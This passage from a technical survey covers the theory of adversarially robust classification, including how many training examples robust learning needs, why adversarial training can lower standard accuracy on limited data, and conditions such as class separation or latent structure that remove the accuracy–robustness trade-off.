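ALPHA performed about as well as the two neural-network methods at small budgets and better at larger ones, so it is competitive on this small dataset with three features. The comparison does not measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on this dataset when it is trained to be robust, because the averages combine standard and robust error and no ordinarily trained classifier was included.

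## How many examples robust learning needs

The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given risk with high probability. Finding a robust classifier can take more examples than finding an accurate one, even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists.

### Two normal classes with an unknown mean

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two equally common, normally distributed classes. An input with label y has mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. The vector θ is unknown to the learner and has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), and at that level each coordinate is a weak feature, like those in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

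One labelled example (x, y) is enough for high standard accuracy. If w = yx, the classifier that outputs the sign of w·x has, with high probability, a standard risk of at most 1 per cent. Robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker takes more data, and the bounds on n, the number of examples, nearly match:

n ≥ c₁ε²√d is enough for a robust risk of at most 1 per cent

n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d leaves every learning method with a robust risk of almost 1/2

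Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. The upper bound covers budgets from d^(−1/4)/4 to 1/4, and below that range one example is enough. The lower bound is an average over vectors θ drawn from a standard normal distribution and holds for any kind of classifier.

The upper bound comes from letting w be the average of yx over the examples. Each entry of w is then the true entry of θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n. On unaltered inputs, the effects of this noise largely cancel across coordinates. Under attack they do not, because the attacker lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum larger. When θ comes from a standard normal distribution and d is large, the classifier's robust accuracy is about 1 − Q(u), where Q(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t and

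u = (√d/σ) · [ 1/√(1 + σ²/n) − 0.80ε ]

With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and one training example, the formula gives a standard accuracy (ε = 0) of 99.996 per cent and a robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 of 0.002 per cent. Ten examples raise the robust accuracy to 99.7 per cent. With unlimited data both accuracies are practically 100 per cent, so the trade-off in the population is negligible, and the one-example classifier is fragile only because it was trained on too little data.

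The lower bound comes from the uncertainty about θ that remains after seeing the sample. Given the sample but not θ, a new input with label y follows a normal distribution with mean yμ̂, where μ̂ is the average w multiplied by n/(σ² + n). If no entry of μ̂ exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract yμ̂ from every input, which gives both classes the same distribution. This attack is the same for every learning method, so no classifier can do better than chance against it.

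Under this description of new inputs, the classes are normal with means ±μ̂, so the fixed-shift argument for known means applies, and the optimal robust classifier soft-thresholds μ̂ by ε. The table gives the approximate number of examples needed for 99 per cent robust accuracy when ε = 0.5 and σ = d^(1/4)/2. In each row, a single example is enough for more than 99.9 per cent standard accuracy.

| Dimension d | Examples needed, plain average | Examples needed, best possible method |
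|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 million | 60 | 20 |
| 100 million | 510 | 110 |

In the last row, every method still performs at chance with 14 examples. The gap between standard and robust learning is modest for inputs the size of a small photograph and grows slowly as inputs get larger. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that a method with prior knowledge of θ could do better.

Their experiments point the same way. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47 per cent of new ones. (Some later methods supply the extra examples without labels to recover accuracy.)

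### A task where rounding saves data

In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every entry of θ and every input coordinate is −1 or +1. Coordinate j of an input equals yθⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθⱼ otherwise. Nakkiran's task for linear classifiers is this model with τ = 0.01 and a learner that knows θ.

One example is again enough for high standard accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For example, with d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the classifier with w = yx is more than 99.9 per cent accurate. As in Nakkiran's task, rounding undoes the attack, here for any ℓ∞ budget below 1, so robustness requires no extra data.

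Without rounding, the same classifier fails at a budget of about 0.04. Linear classifiers need on the order of ε²d / log d examples to do clearly better than chance under attack, or about √d / log d when ε is close to τ. Once the budget exceeds 3τ (0.3 in this example), every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/6, no matter how much data it learns from.

Adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

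### Guarantees for every distribution

Both models assume a distribution of a particular shape. A distribution-free guarantee applies to a fixed function class and must hold for any distribution the examples might come from. Learning theorists call this setting PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning.

The relevant measure of the class's size here is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Classifiers on a line that output +1 above some threshold and −1 below it have V = 1, because they can give one point either label but cannot label the lower of two points +1 and the higher one −1. Linear classifiers of the form "sign of w·x" in d dimensions have V = d.

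In ordinary learning, a method can choose the classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. If the class contains a perfect classifier, this method needs on the order of V/t examples to reach a standard risk of t, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Otherwise, it needs on the order of V/t² examples to come within t of the risk of the best classifier in the class. No method can improve on these orders for all distributions.

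The robust version of the method chooses the classifier with the fewest robust errors, which are training examples that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. Adversarial training approximates this choice. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the robust method can fail even when V = 1 and the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk.

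Their construction starts with 300 points, all labelled +1 and so far apart that the regions within an attacker's reach of each point never overlap. For every choice of 100 of these points, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single spot near each of the 100 and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same spot, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. Every classifier labels all 300 unaltered points correctly, but an attacker can fool it at 100 of them.

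Now suppose the data come from 200 of the points, chosen at random, and the learner gets 100 examples. Some classifier in the class is vulnerable only at the 100 points that never occur, so its robust risk is zero. The learner can choose a classifier that is safe at every point in its sample, but it cannot tell which of the remaining points occur, so on average at least a quarter of future inputs are open to attack. The same construction works with 3m points and m examples for every m. Montasser and colleagues combined these classes into a single class with V = 1 for which no sample size is enough.

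The failure affects every proper method, meaning one that must return a member of the class. An improper method may return something else, such as a majority vote. In the example with 300 points, a vote among any three of the classifiers outputs +1 everywhere, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any spot.

Montasser and colleagues used such a vote to show that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. Their method trains robustly on many small subsets of the data, then combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on inputs that the classifiers so far get wrong. The final vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example. It is also reliable on new inputs, because a limited number of training examples determines the whole vote.

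That number is of order V·V*, where V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose outputs can form every possible pattern as the input varies. V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for V = 10, so the sample size in their guarantee can be about 2,000 times that of ordinary learning, before logarithmic factors. They left open whether robust learning needs this many examples.

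### Voting over random halves of the data

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that order V/t examples are enough when some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, and order V/t² otherwise. Here V is the VC dimension of the class, and t is the allowed excess robust risk over the best classifier in the class. The same orders apply to ordinary learning. The bounds hold for every perturbation set, the set of inputs to which an attacker may move x. They cannot be improved in general, because ordinary learning is the case in which the attacker cannot move x.

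Binomial bagging keeps each training example with probability 1/2, finds the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the examples kept, and repeats this for other random subsets. The resulting classifiers then vote. Voting helps because an attacker must find a single input that at least half the classifiers get wrong, instead of one that fools a particular classifier.

When the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk, a counting argument bounds the risk of the vote. We leave out each of the n training examples in turn, take the vote over all subsets of the others, and check whether an attacker could make the vote misclassify the example left out. Let q be the number of failures, and for each failure i, let zᵢ be a perturbed input at which the vote is wrong.

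At each zᵢ, at least half the classifiers trained without example i are wrong. Half of all subsets leave out example i, so at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Averaged over all subsets, the number of these points where the classifier is wrong is therefore at least q/4, so at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of them.

But a classifier trained on example i is correct at zᵢ, since it makes no robust errors on its own training examples. A classifier that is wrong at a particular set of q/5 points must come from a subset that omits all the corresponding examples, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do. By Sauer's lemma, the classifiers in the class can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of errors on q points when q is at least V. Therefore

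1/16 ≤ (eq/V)^V · 2^(−q/5)

The exponential term shrinks faster than the number of patterns grows, so q cannot be large. For V = 1 and q = 60, the right-hand side is 0.04, which is below 1/16. In general, q is at most 60V, whatever the sample size. A new input can be treated as a left-out example, so the average robust risk of the vote is at most about 60V/n.

Averaging over votes trained on initial segments of the sample then gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. If no classifier in the class has zero robust risk, Hanneke and Shaeiri replace the simple majority with a threshold chosen using held-out examples.

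Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently obtained the order V/t slightly earlier for classes with a perfectly robust classifier, using random samples drawn with replacement. His bound for other classes has extra logarithmic factors. He also proved that, for some classes, a method that learns about the class only through robust training runs needs at least V* of them, even with unlimited data. Learning from fewer examples can therefore still require many training runs, although for linear classifiers V* is only of order V.

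The guarantee is of little direct use for deep networks, because their ability to fit random labels suggests that their VC dimension V is at least as large as the training set size n, which would make 60V/n greater than 1.

### Particular distributions and the worst case

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that an attacker can raise the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor. This is consistent with the Gaussian model, in which robust learning needs more data than standard learning, because both requirements in that model are far below the worst case. Linear classifiers in 100 million dimensions have a VC dimension of 100 million, so a guarantee for every distribution requires at least on the order of 100 million examples, with or without an attacker. In the Gaussian task of that dimension, one example gives high standard accuracy, and a few hundred give high robust accuracy.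 The theorem still allows large increases like this on distributions where ordinary learning is easy.

Their guarantee bounds the learner's robust risk relative to the lowest robust risk in the class, so it does not limit how much standard accuracy the learner gives up. If that lowest risk is zero, the learner need not give up any standard accuracy, because standard risk never exceeds robust risk. In the task with alternating labels, however, the lowest robust risk is 1/2, and any classifier's standard and robust risks add up to at least 1. A learner whose robust risk is within t of the lowest therefore has a standard risk of at least 1/2 − t, even if its class contains the Bayes classifier.

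## How adversarial training loses accuracy on limited data

Adversarial training on limited data may return a less accurate predictor even when an accurate and robust one exists, as Raghunathan and colleagues proved for linear regression. Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and adding correctly labelled, slightly altered copies of the examples changes which one training returns. Accuracy here is measured by standard risk, the average squared error on unaltered inputs.

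### How a correct example can do harm

A version of Raghunathan and colleagues' three-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the true value of an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The training set has one input, (0, 0, 1), with the value 1. Infinitely many weight vectors fit it exactly, and training returns the shortest, which is (0, 0, 1).

We then add the altered copy (0.01, 0.01, 0.99). Its true value is also 1, so the label is right. To fit both examples, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest such vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1). Adding the copy halves the error in the first weight to 0.5 but creates an error of 0.5 in the second, which was correct before.

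The effect on standard risk depends on how much each coordinate varies. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of x₁ and x₂, the standard risk is λ₁ times the squared error in the first weight plus λ₂ times the squared error in the second:

| Training data | Weights | Standard risk, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Standard risk, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
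| Original example and altered copy | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2.75 |

For true weights (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), a copy of this kind makes the first two learned weights both equal to (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. It therefore raises standard risk when

(λ₁ + λ₂)(θ₁ − θ₂)²/4 > λ₁θ₁² + λ₂θ₂²

If θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, collecting the terms in λ₁ and λ₂ and dividing by θ₁ + θ₂ gives

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

When θ₂ = 0, the copy does harm if λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

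Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues covers any number of examples and copies. Let v be the part of the true weights that the copies reveal and u the part that stays unknown. These two parts are perpendicular. Ordinary training misses v + u, while training with the copies misses only u. If Σ is the matrix of average products of the input coordinates, the copies change the standard risk by

uᵀΣu − (v + u)ᵀΣ(v + u) = −vᵀΣv − 2uᵀΣv

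The term −vᵀΣv is the benefit of learning v. The other term can be positive and outweigh it, as in the example, where the two terms are −2.75 and +4.5. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, uᵀΣv is zero and the copies cannot increase the error. With enough data, the examples and copies together determine all the weights, so u is zero and the copies again cannot increase the error.

The harm arises because choosing the shortest vector treats all directions alike, while standard risk gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary more. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that risk can increase by a large amount only if the true weight vector is much longer than the one ordinary training finds, so the true function must be more complex than the learned one.

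Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, had found the same effect when fitting curves. Their inputs are nearly always whole numbers, and the true function rounds its input to the nearest whole number. Training penalises curves for bending. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a nearly straight line, which is close to correct at almost every input. Adversarial training has to flatten the curve around each example, which produces a staircase that predicts poorly at whole numbers missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, no whole numbers are missing, and adversarial training has the lower standard risk.

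The training problem in this task is convex, so failure to find the minimum cannot explain the lost accuracy. If the true function is constant, adversarial training helps at every sample size, because requiring neighbouring points to have the same value averages out label noise.

### Robust self-training

Unlabelled inputs can correct the mismatch because they show how much inputs vary in each direction. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary predictor on the labelled examples and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains adversarially on both sets.

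Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a linear version with unlimited unlabelled data, which amounts to knowing Σ. Among the weight vectors that fit the labelled examples and give the same prediction under every allowed perturbation, this version selects the one whose predictions are closest, on average, to those of the ordinary predictor. The selected predictor's standard risk is never higher than the ordinary predictor's, and its robust risk equals its standard risk (Theorem 2).

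The robust risk equals the standard risk because no allowed perturbation changes a prediction. The bound on standard risk follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The true weights also meet the requirements, and the method measures distance by the average squared difference between predictions, so its choice is a perpendicular projection of the ordinary solution. Therefore

risk of the ordinary predictor = squared distance moved + risk of the self-trained predictor

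In the example with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the method returns weights of about (0.91, 0.09, 1). Their standard risk is 0.09, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.75 for training with the altered copy. The theorem requires noiseless labels and perturbations that never change the true value.

Raghunathan and colleagues then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

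| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, robust self-training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, robust self-training | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy, and recovered more than half of the standard accuracy that adversarial training had lost. Ordinary self-training on the same images, which is the fairest comparison, was still 4.6 percentage points more accurate. This suggests that limited data is one cause of the loss, but it may not be the only one.

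At smaller budgets, the method gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training. A smaller network reached 95.6 per cent at a budget of 1/255 and 95.2 per cent at 2/255, compared with 94.6 per cent for ordinary training. But ordinary training used no unlabelled images, so the extra data could account for the difference.

### Few examples and many examples

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many, the opposite of what we would expect if scarce data caused the loss.

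On MNIST, part of this pattern may come from optimisation. With the full training set and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues saw standard accuracy fall from 99.3 to 97.4 per cent. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) attribute the drop to adversarial training that had not converged. With different initial weights, they reached the same robust accuracy without the drop. Adversarial training still helped most when there were few training digits.

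The loss is larger on CIFAR-10. With the full training set and a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network from 92.2 to 79.6 per cent. Including unaltered images in every training batch raised standard accuracy to 84.7 per cent but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9 to 37.6 per cent.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on 1,250 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbation budgets of up to 4/255. The accuracy gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks narrowed as the training set grew. But they noted that with only about 100 images, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, so the gap may widen before it narrows as more images are added.

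### When more data widens the gap

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found a similar curve in a theoretical model with two normally distributed classes and a linear loss, −y w·x. As Raghunathan and colleagues describe the result, the gap in standard risk against a weak attacker first grows with the sample size and then shrinks to zero. Against a strong attacker, a gap remains even with unlimited data.

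A calculation with this loss shows how both cases arise. Take the 10,000 weak features from the earlier example, each with mean 0.03y and variance 1, without the strong feature. Let every weight lie between −1 and 1. Ordinary training then gives each feature a weight of +1 or −1, according to the sign of its average product with the label in the sample. Adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attacker does the same, except that it drops every feature whose average product is smaller than ε in absolute value. The approximate standard accuracies are:

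| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.024 | Adversarial training, ε = 0.036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.0% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

With 100 examples, the noise in each average is 0.1, more than three times the true mean, so ordinary training gives many features weights with the wrong sign. Small averages are the least reliable, so adversarial training improves accuracy by dropping them. With 10,000 examples, the noise is 0.01 and nearly all the signs are right, so adversarial training mostly discards useful features.

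As the sample grows, the result depends on whether the budget exceeds the true mean of 0.03. At ε = 0.024, nearly every average comes to exceed the budget, and adversarial training keeps all the features. At ε = 0.036, nearly every average falls below the budget, so more data makes the classifier worse until it has no features left. An attacker with this larger budget can erase every feature, so no robust classifier does better than chance.

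The column for ε = 0.024 has both the early benefit that Tsipras and colleagues observed and the later narrowing that Raghunathan and colleagues observed, so the two observations can both hold. But the accuracy loss in this column peaks at only about half a percentage point, far less than on CIFAR-10, so these results don't explain the size of the loss in deep networks.

### Exact accuracies when examples and features grow together

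Other losses require more elaborate calculations. One approach lets the number of examples n and the number of features d grow without limit while n/d stays fixed. Chance differences between samples then average out, and each accuracy settles at a value that depends on n/d. Solving an optimisation problem with a few unknowns gives that value.

Javanmard and colleagues obtained their results for linear regression in this way. There, the part of the loss that remains with unlimited data follows from a short calculation. Suppose the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, the true weights θ* have length 1, and the labels contain noise with standard deviation 0.5. If a predictor θ has errors with standard deviation s, an ℓ2 attacker can enlarge each error by ε‖θ‖, so the average squared error under attack is

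s² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖²

For ε = 0.5, the error under attack is lowest at about θ = 0.73θ*. Using this shorter vector instead of the true weights θ* lowers the error under attack from 0.90 to 0.79 but raises the error on clean inputs from 0.25 to 0.32. More data can remove only the additional error that comes from estimating θ* from a finite sample.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, extended the method to two normal classes with means ±μ and linear classifiers that output the sign of w·x. Their formulas take in n/d, the length of μ, the distribution of its entries, the training loss, and the attacker's norm and budget. They give out the length of the learned weights w, their component along μ and their dual norm, which measures how far the attacker can move w·x. The dual norm is ‖w‖₂ for an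 ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker. If every feature has variance 1,

standard accuracy = 1 − Q( μ·w / ‖w‖₂ )

robust accuracy = 1 − Q( (μ·w − ε × dual norm of w) / ‖w‖₂ )

Below a sharp threshold in n/d, some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under attack, and above it none does. For ‖μ‖ = 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 examples per feature without an attacker and 1.5 against an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.5.

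Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plotted standard and robust accuracy against the attacker's budget for 400 features and a mean of length close to 1. The predicted curves almost exactly matched the averages of 100 simulated runs. Against an ℓ2 attacker, standard accuracy is flat at first and then rises. With two examples per feature, the formulas give a standard accuracy of 71.8 per cent for every budget up to about 0.33. Accuracy is constant in that range because training converges to the same classifier whatever the budget, the one whose boundary is as far as possible in ℓ2 distance from the nearest training example.

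At budgets above 0.33, no linear classifier classifies every training example correctly under attack. With the logistic loss, a common smooth loss, the learned weights then approach the unweighted average of yx as the budget grows, which raises standard accuracy towards 79.3 per cent. Robust accuracy falls throughout and is below 60 per cent in this range. The Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 84.1 per cent and is also the optimal robust classifier for every budget below 1, so more data can remove the whole shortfall at those budgets.

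With enough examples per feature, the plotted standard accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker falls, rises and then falls again as the attacker's budget grows. Part of the loss remains even with unlimited data, because the optimal robust classifier soft-thresholds the means: it ignores features whose means are smaller than the budget and shrinks the weights of the rest. If the 400 means are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.05 and the budget is 0.04, this classifier drops 58 per cent of the features. Its standard accuracy is 81.1 per cent, compared with 84.1 for the optimal standard classifier, and its robust accuracy is 68.5 per cent, compared with 64.1. More data removes only the loss beyond these three points of standard accuracy.

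These results describe particular training methods. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open what trade-off the best possible method could achieve at a given n/d.

### Unequal variances and stochastic gradient descent

The analysis of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also covers classes whose features are correlated or have unequal variances. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use such inputs to isolate the attacks that succeed only because a classifier has not learned the true rule. Let w* be the true weights and w the learned ones. They count only attacks that leave w*·x unchanged, so an ℓ2 attacker can exploit only w⊥, the part of w perpendicular to w*. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, such an attack can change the output on a share of inputs equal to

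1 − 2Q( ε‖w⊥‖₂ / √(wᵀΣw) )

Suppose there are 1,000 features with variance 1/1,000 each, so that a typical input has length 1, and let ε = 0.1. If the cosine of the angle between w and w* is 0.99, the two classifiers disagree on 4.5 per cent of unaltered inputs, but these attacks can change the output on 34 per cent. At a cosine of 0.95, the figures are 10 and 68 per cent. An error along a direction in which inputs hardly vary barely affects standard accuracy, but it helps the attacker as much as any other error of the same size.

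Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. The inputs come from two normal classes that may have different covariances. As the number of features grows, a system of differential equations predicts the robust risk throughout training.

For regression with a single class of inputs, Sabelli shows that the robust risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would under ordinary training with a changing step size and a changing penalty on the squared length of the weights. No constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, although one does in ordinary regression without noise. If training converges, it reaches the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed penalty of this kind. The penalty shrinks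 the weights most in the directions where the inputs vary least. If all features have the same variance, it scales the weights down uniformly, as in the example where the most robust predictor was 0.73θ*.

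## Separated classes and other conditions that remove the trade-off

More data can restore lost accuracy only if some classifier is both accurate and robust. Such a classifier exists if the classes lie far enough apart. A classifier that is nearly accurate and robust also exists if each input repeats a few hidden variables many times. Other proposals remove the trade-off by changing which perturbations count as attacks.

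### Classes more than 2ε apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that separated classes allow perfect robust accuracy. Their classifier outputs the class that contains the point nearest to the input.

Suppose x belongs to class A and an attacker moves it to x′, at most ε away. Then x′ is within ε of class A. Every point of every other class is more than 2ε from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than ε from x′. Class A is therefore still the closest class, and the classifier labels x′ correctly. The argument works for any norm and any number of classes.

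The classifier is also smooth. With two classes, it outputs the sign of

f(x) = [ distance to class −1 − distance to class +1 ] / (2ε)

Moving x by a distance s changes each of the two distances by at most s, so f changes by at most s/ε. At an input labelled +1, the second distance is zero and the first exceeds 2ε, so f is above 1. A perturbation of size ε lowers f by at most 1, so f stays positive.

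The trade-off can also disappear when labels are noisy. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) assumes only that no input lies within ε of a point where the Bayes classifier gives a different label. An attack then never changes the Bayes classifier's output, so its robust risk equals its standard risk, and no classifier can do better on either. In the paper's example, inputs fill two squares that lie 2 apart, and 30 per cent of the labels in each square are the opposite of the majority label. For ℓ∞ budgets up to 1, a classifier that separates the squares has a standard and robust risk of 30 per cent, the lowest possible.

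Suggala and colleagues also prove that the margin is necessary, but for a different objective, standard risk plus λ times the boundary error. A large λ favours classifiers with little boundary error even when their robust risk is high. For example, two equally large normal classes with means ±1 and variance 1 have no margin. With ε = 0.5 and λ above about 2.3, a constant classifier scores better on this objective than the midpoint classifier, although its standard and robust risks are both higher. The midpoint classifier minimises both risks, so a population trade-off can be absent even without a margin.

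### Distances between real images

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of the four, Restricted ImageNet, consists of photographs from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Required distance 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images |
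|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images (three of 73,257 for SVHN). Yang and colleagues conclude from these distances and their theorem that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

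The theorem, however, requires a gap between all inputs that can occur, not just between those in a sample. In high dimensions, even overlapping classes produce samples that look well separated. The model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06 certainly has a population trade-off. Yet among 50,000 examples from it, the closest two with opposite labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, or 36 times the required distance. Yang and colleagues argue that this model does not describe images because its classes are not separated, but their measurement could not have detected such overlap.

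They acknowledge that the underlying classes may be closer together than the samples are. But they argue that any close pairs must be rare, so high accuracy and robustness on the existing test sets should still be possible.

Human judgments suggest a smaller margin. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can alter the label people give a CIFAR-10 image. The measured distance of 0.212 still satisfies the requirement at that budget. Both findings can hold because an altered image need not resemble any photograph in the dataset.

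### Existence without a way to learn

The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible member of each class, which nobody knows. Replacing each class with its training examples gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which can be inaccurate even when the classes are separated, because a new image can be far from all training images of other classes and even farther from those of its own. A robust classifier for separated classes may also require an enormous network, or more training examples than a classifier that only has to be accurate.

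Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. Networks can therefore represent such classifiers for those datasets, but how to train them from ordinary data remained an open question.

Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did much worse on new images, as in the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues. Standard accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent on training images to 83.5 per cent on test images, and robust accuracy fell from 93.5 to 43.5 per cent. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy on SVHN. With one robust training method, it raised standard accuracy from 92.4 to 95.2 per cent and robust accuracy from 51.4 to 55.2 per cent. An ordinarily trained network with dropout still had higher standard accuracy, at 96.7 per cent.

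### Inputs that repeat a few hidden variables

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, allow the classes to overlap and assume instead that inputs have a low-dimensional structure. Each input comes from k hidden variables z, with k smaller than the input dimension d. Given the label y, the hidden variables are independent and normal, with mean yμ and variance 1. The input is

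x = φ(Wz)

where W is a d × k matrix and φ is a function, applied to each coordinate, whose slope is at least some c > 0. Let σ_min(W) be the smallest factor by which W stretches any change in z. Against an ℓp attacker with p ≥ 2, the boundary error of the Bayes classifier vanishes as d grows if

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0

For an ℓ2 attacker, the factor that depends on d equals 1. Shifting the hidden variables by s requires changing x by at least c · σ_min(W) · s, so an attacker with budget ε can shift them by at most ε/(c · σ_min(W)). The Bayes classifier compares μ·z with a threshold and ignores changes that no hidden shift could produce. An attack therefore succeeds only on inputs whose hidden position along μ is within that distance of the threshold. A normal density with variance 1 never exceeds 0.40, so the boundary error is at most 0.40 · ε/(c · σ_min(W)). No classifier has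 a robust risk below the Bayes risk, so a Bayes classifier with almost no boundary error is nearly optimal for both standard and robust risk.

Suppose that φ leaves its input unchanged and W stretches every direction by √(d/k), which can give each input coordinate a variance of 1. An attack with ε = 0.5 then acts on the hidden variables like one with ε = 0.5/√(d/k). In the earlier example with normal classes of 20 and 80 per cent, the most robust classifier lost 2.5 percentage points of standard accuracy at ε = 0.5. With 100 input coordinates per hidden variable (d/k = 100), it loses 0.01 points. For CIFAR-10, Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate of about 35 hidden dimensions behind the 3,072 pixel values, which gives a d/k of about 88.

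The protection arises because the inputs grow longer while the attacker's budget stays fixed. It disappears against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every coordinate by up to ε at once. With the same W, the condition becomes ε√k → 0, and the ratio d/k no longer matters. For k = 35 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the boundary error is 24 per cent, however many coordinates there are.

Low-dimensional structure also does not make every accurate classifier robust. The inputs fill only a k-dimensional surface, so classifiers that agree on this surface have the same standard risk, even if they differ elsewhere. Suggala and colleagues proved for a similar model that ordinary training from random initial weights can produce a classifier that has the lowest standard risk but fails on at least 95 per cent of inputs under a small ℓ∞ attack. The random weights in directions where the inputs do not vary have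 no effect on the training loss, so training does not remove them.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier does remove them, because they help the attacker without changing the score of any training example. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that, when φ leaves its input unchanged, the boundary error of such a classifier vanishes under the same condition on W, even though the training method doesn't use W. The result doesn't guarantee a low standard risk.

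Like Richardson and Weiss, they computed the Bayes classifier for images drawn from fitted normal distributions, in this case images of handwritten zeros and sixes. The attacks that fooled it on a sample six changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 22.6 with 1 hidden dimension, 11 with 10 and 7 with 100. But they designed the attacks against a separately trained neural network, so smaller changes might have fooled the Bayes classifier.

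### Attacks that change the true label

Suppose inputs lie on a line and the true label is +1 from zero upwards and −1 below. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move the input 0.05 to −0.05. Robust risk still uses the original label, +1, so it counts an output of −1 at −0.05 as an error, even though −1 is the true label there.

Suggala and colleagues regard such errors as an artefact of the definition. They choose a reference classifier g, such as human judgement, and count an attack only if g gives the altered input the same label as the original. Their adversarial risk is

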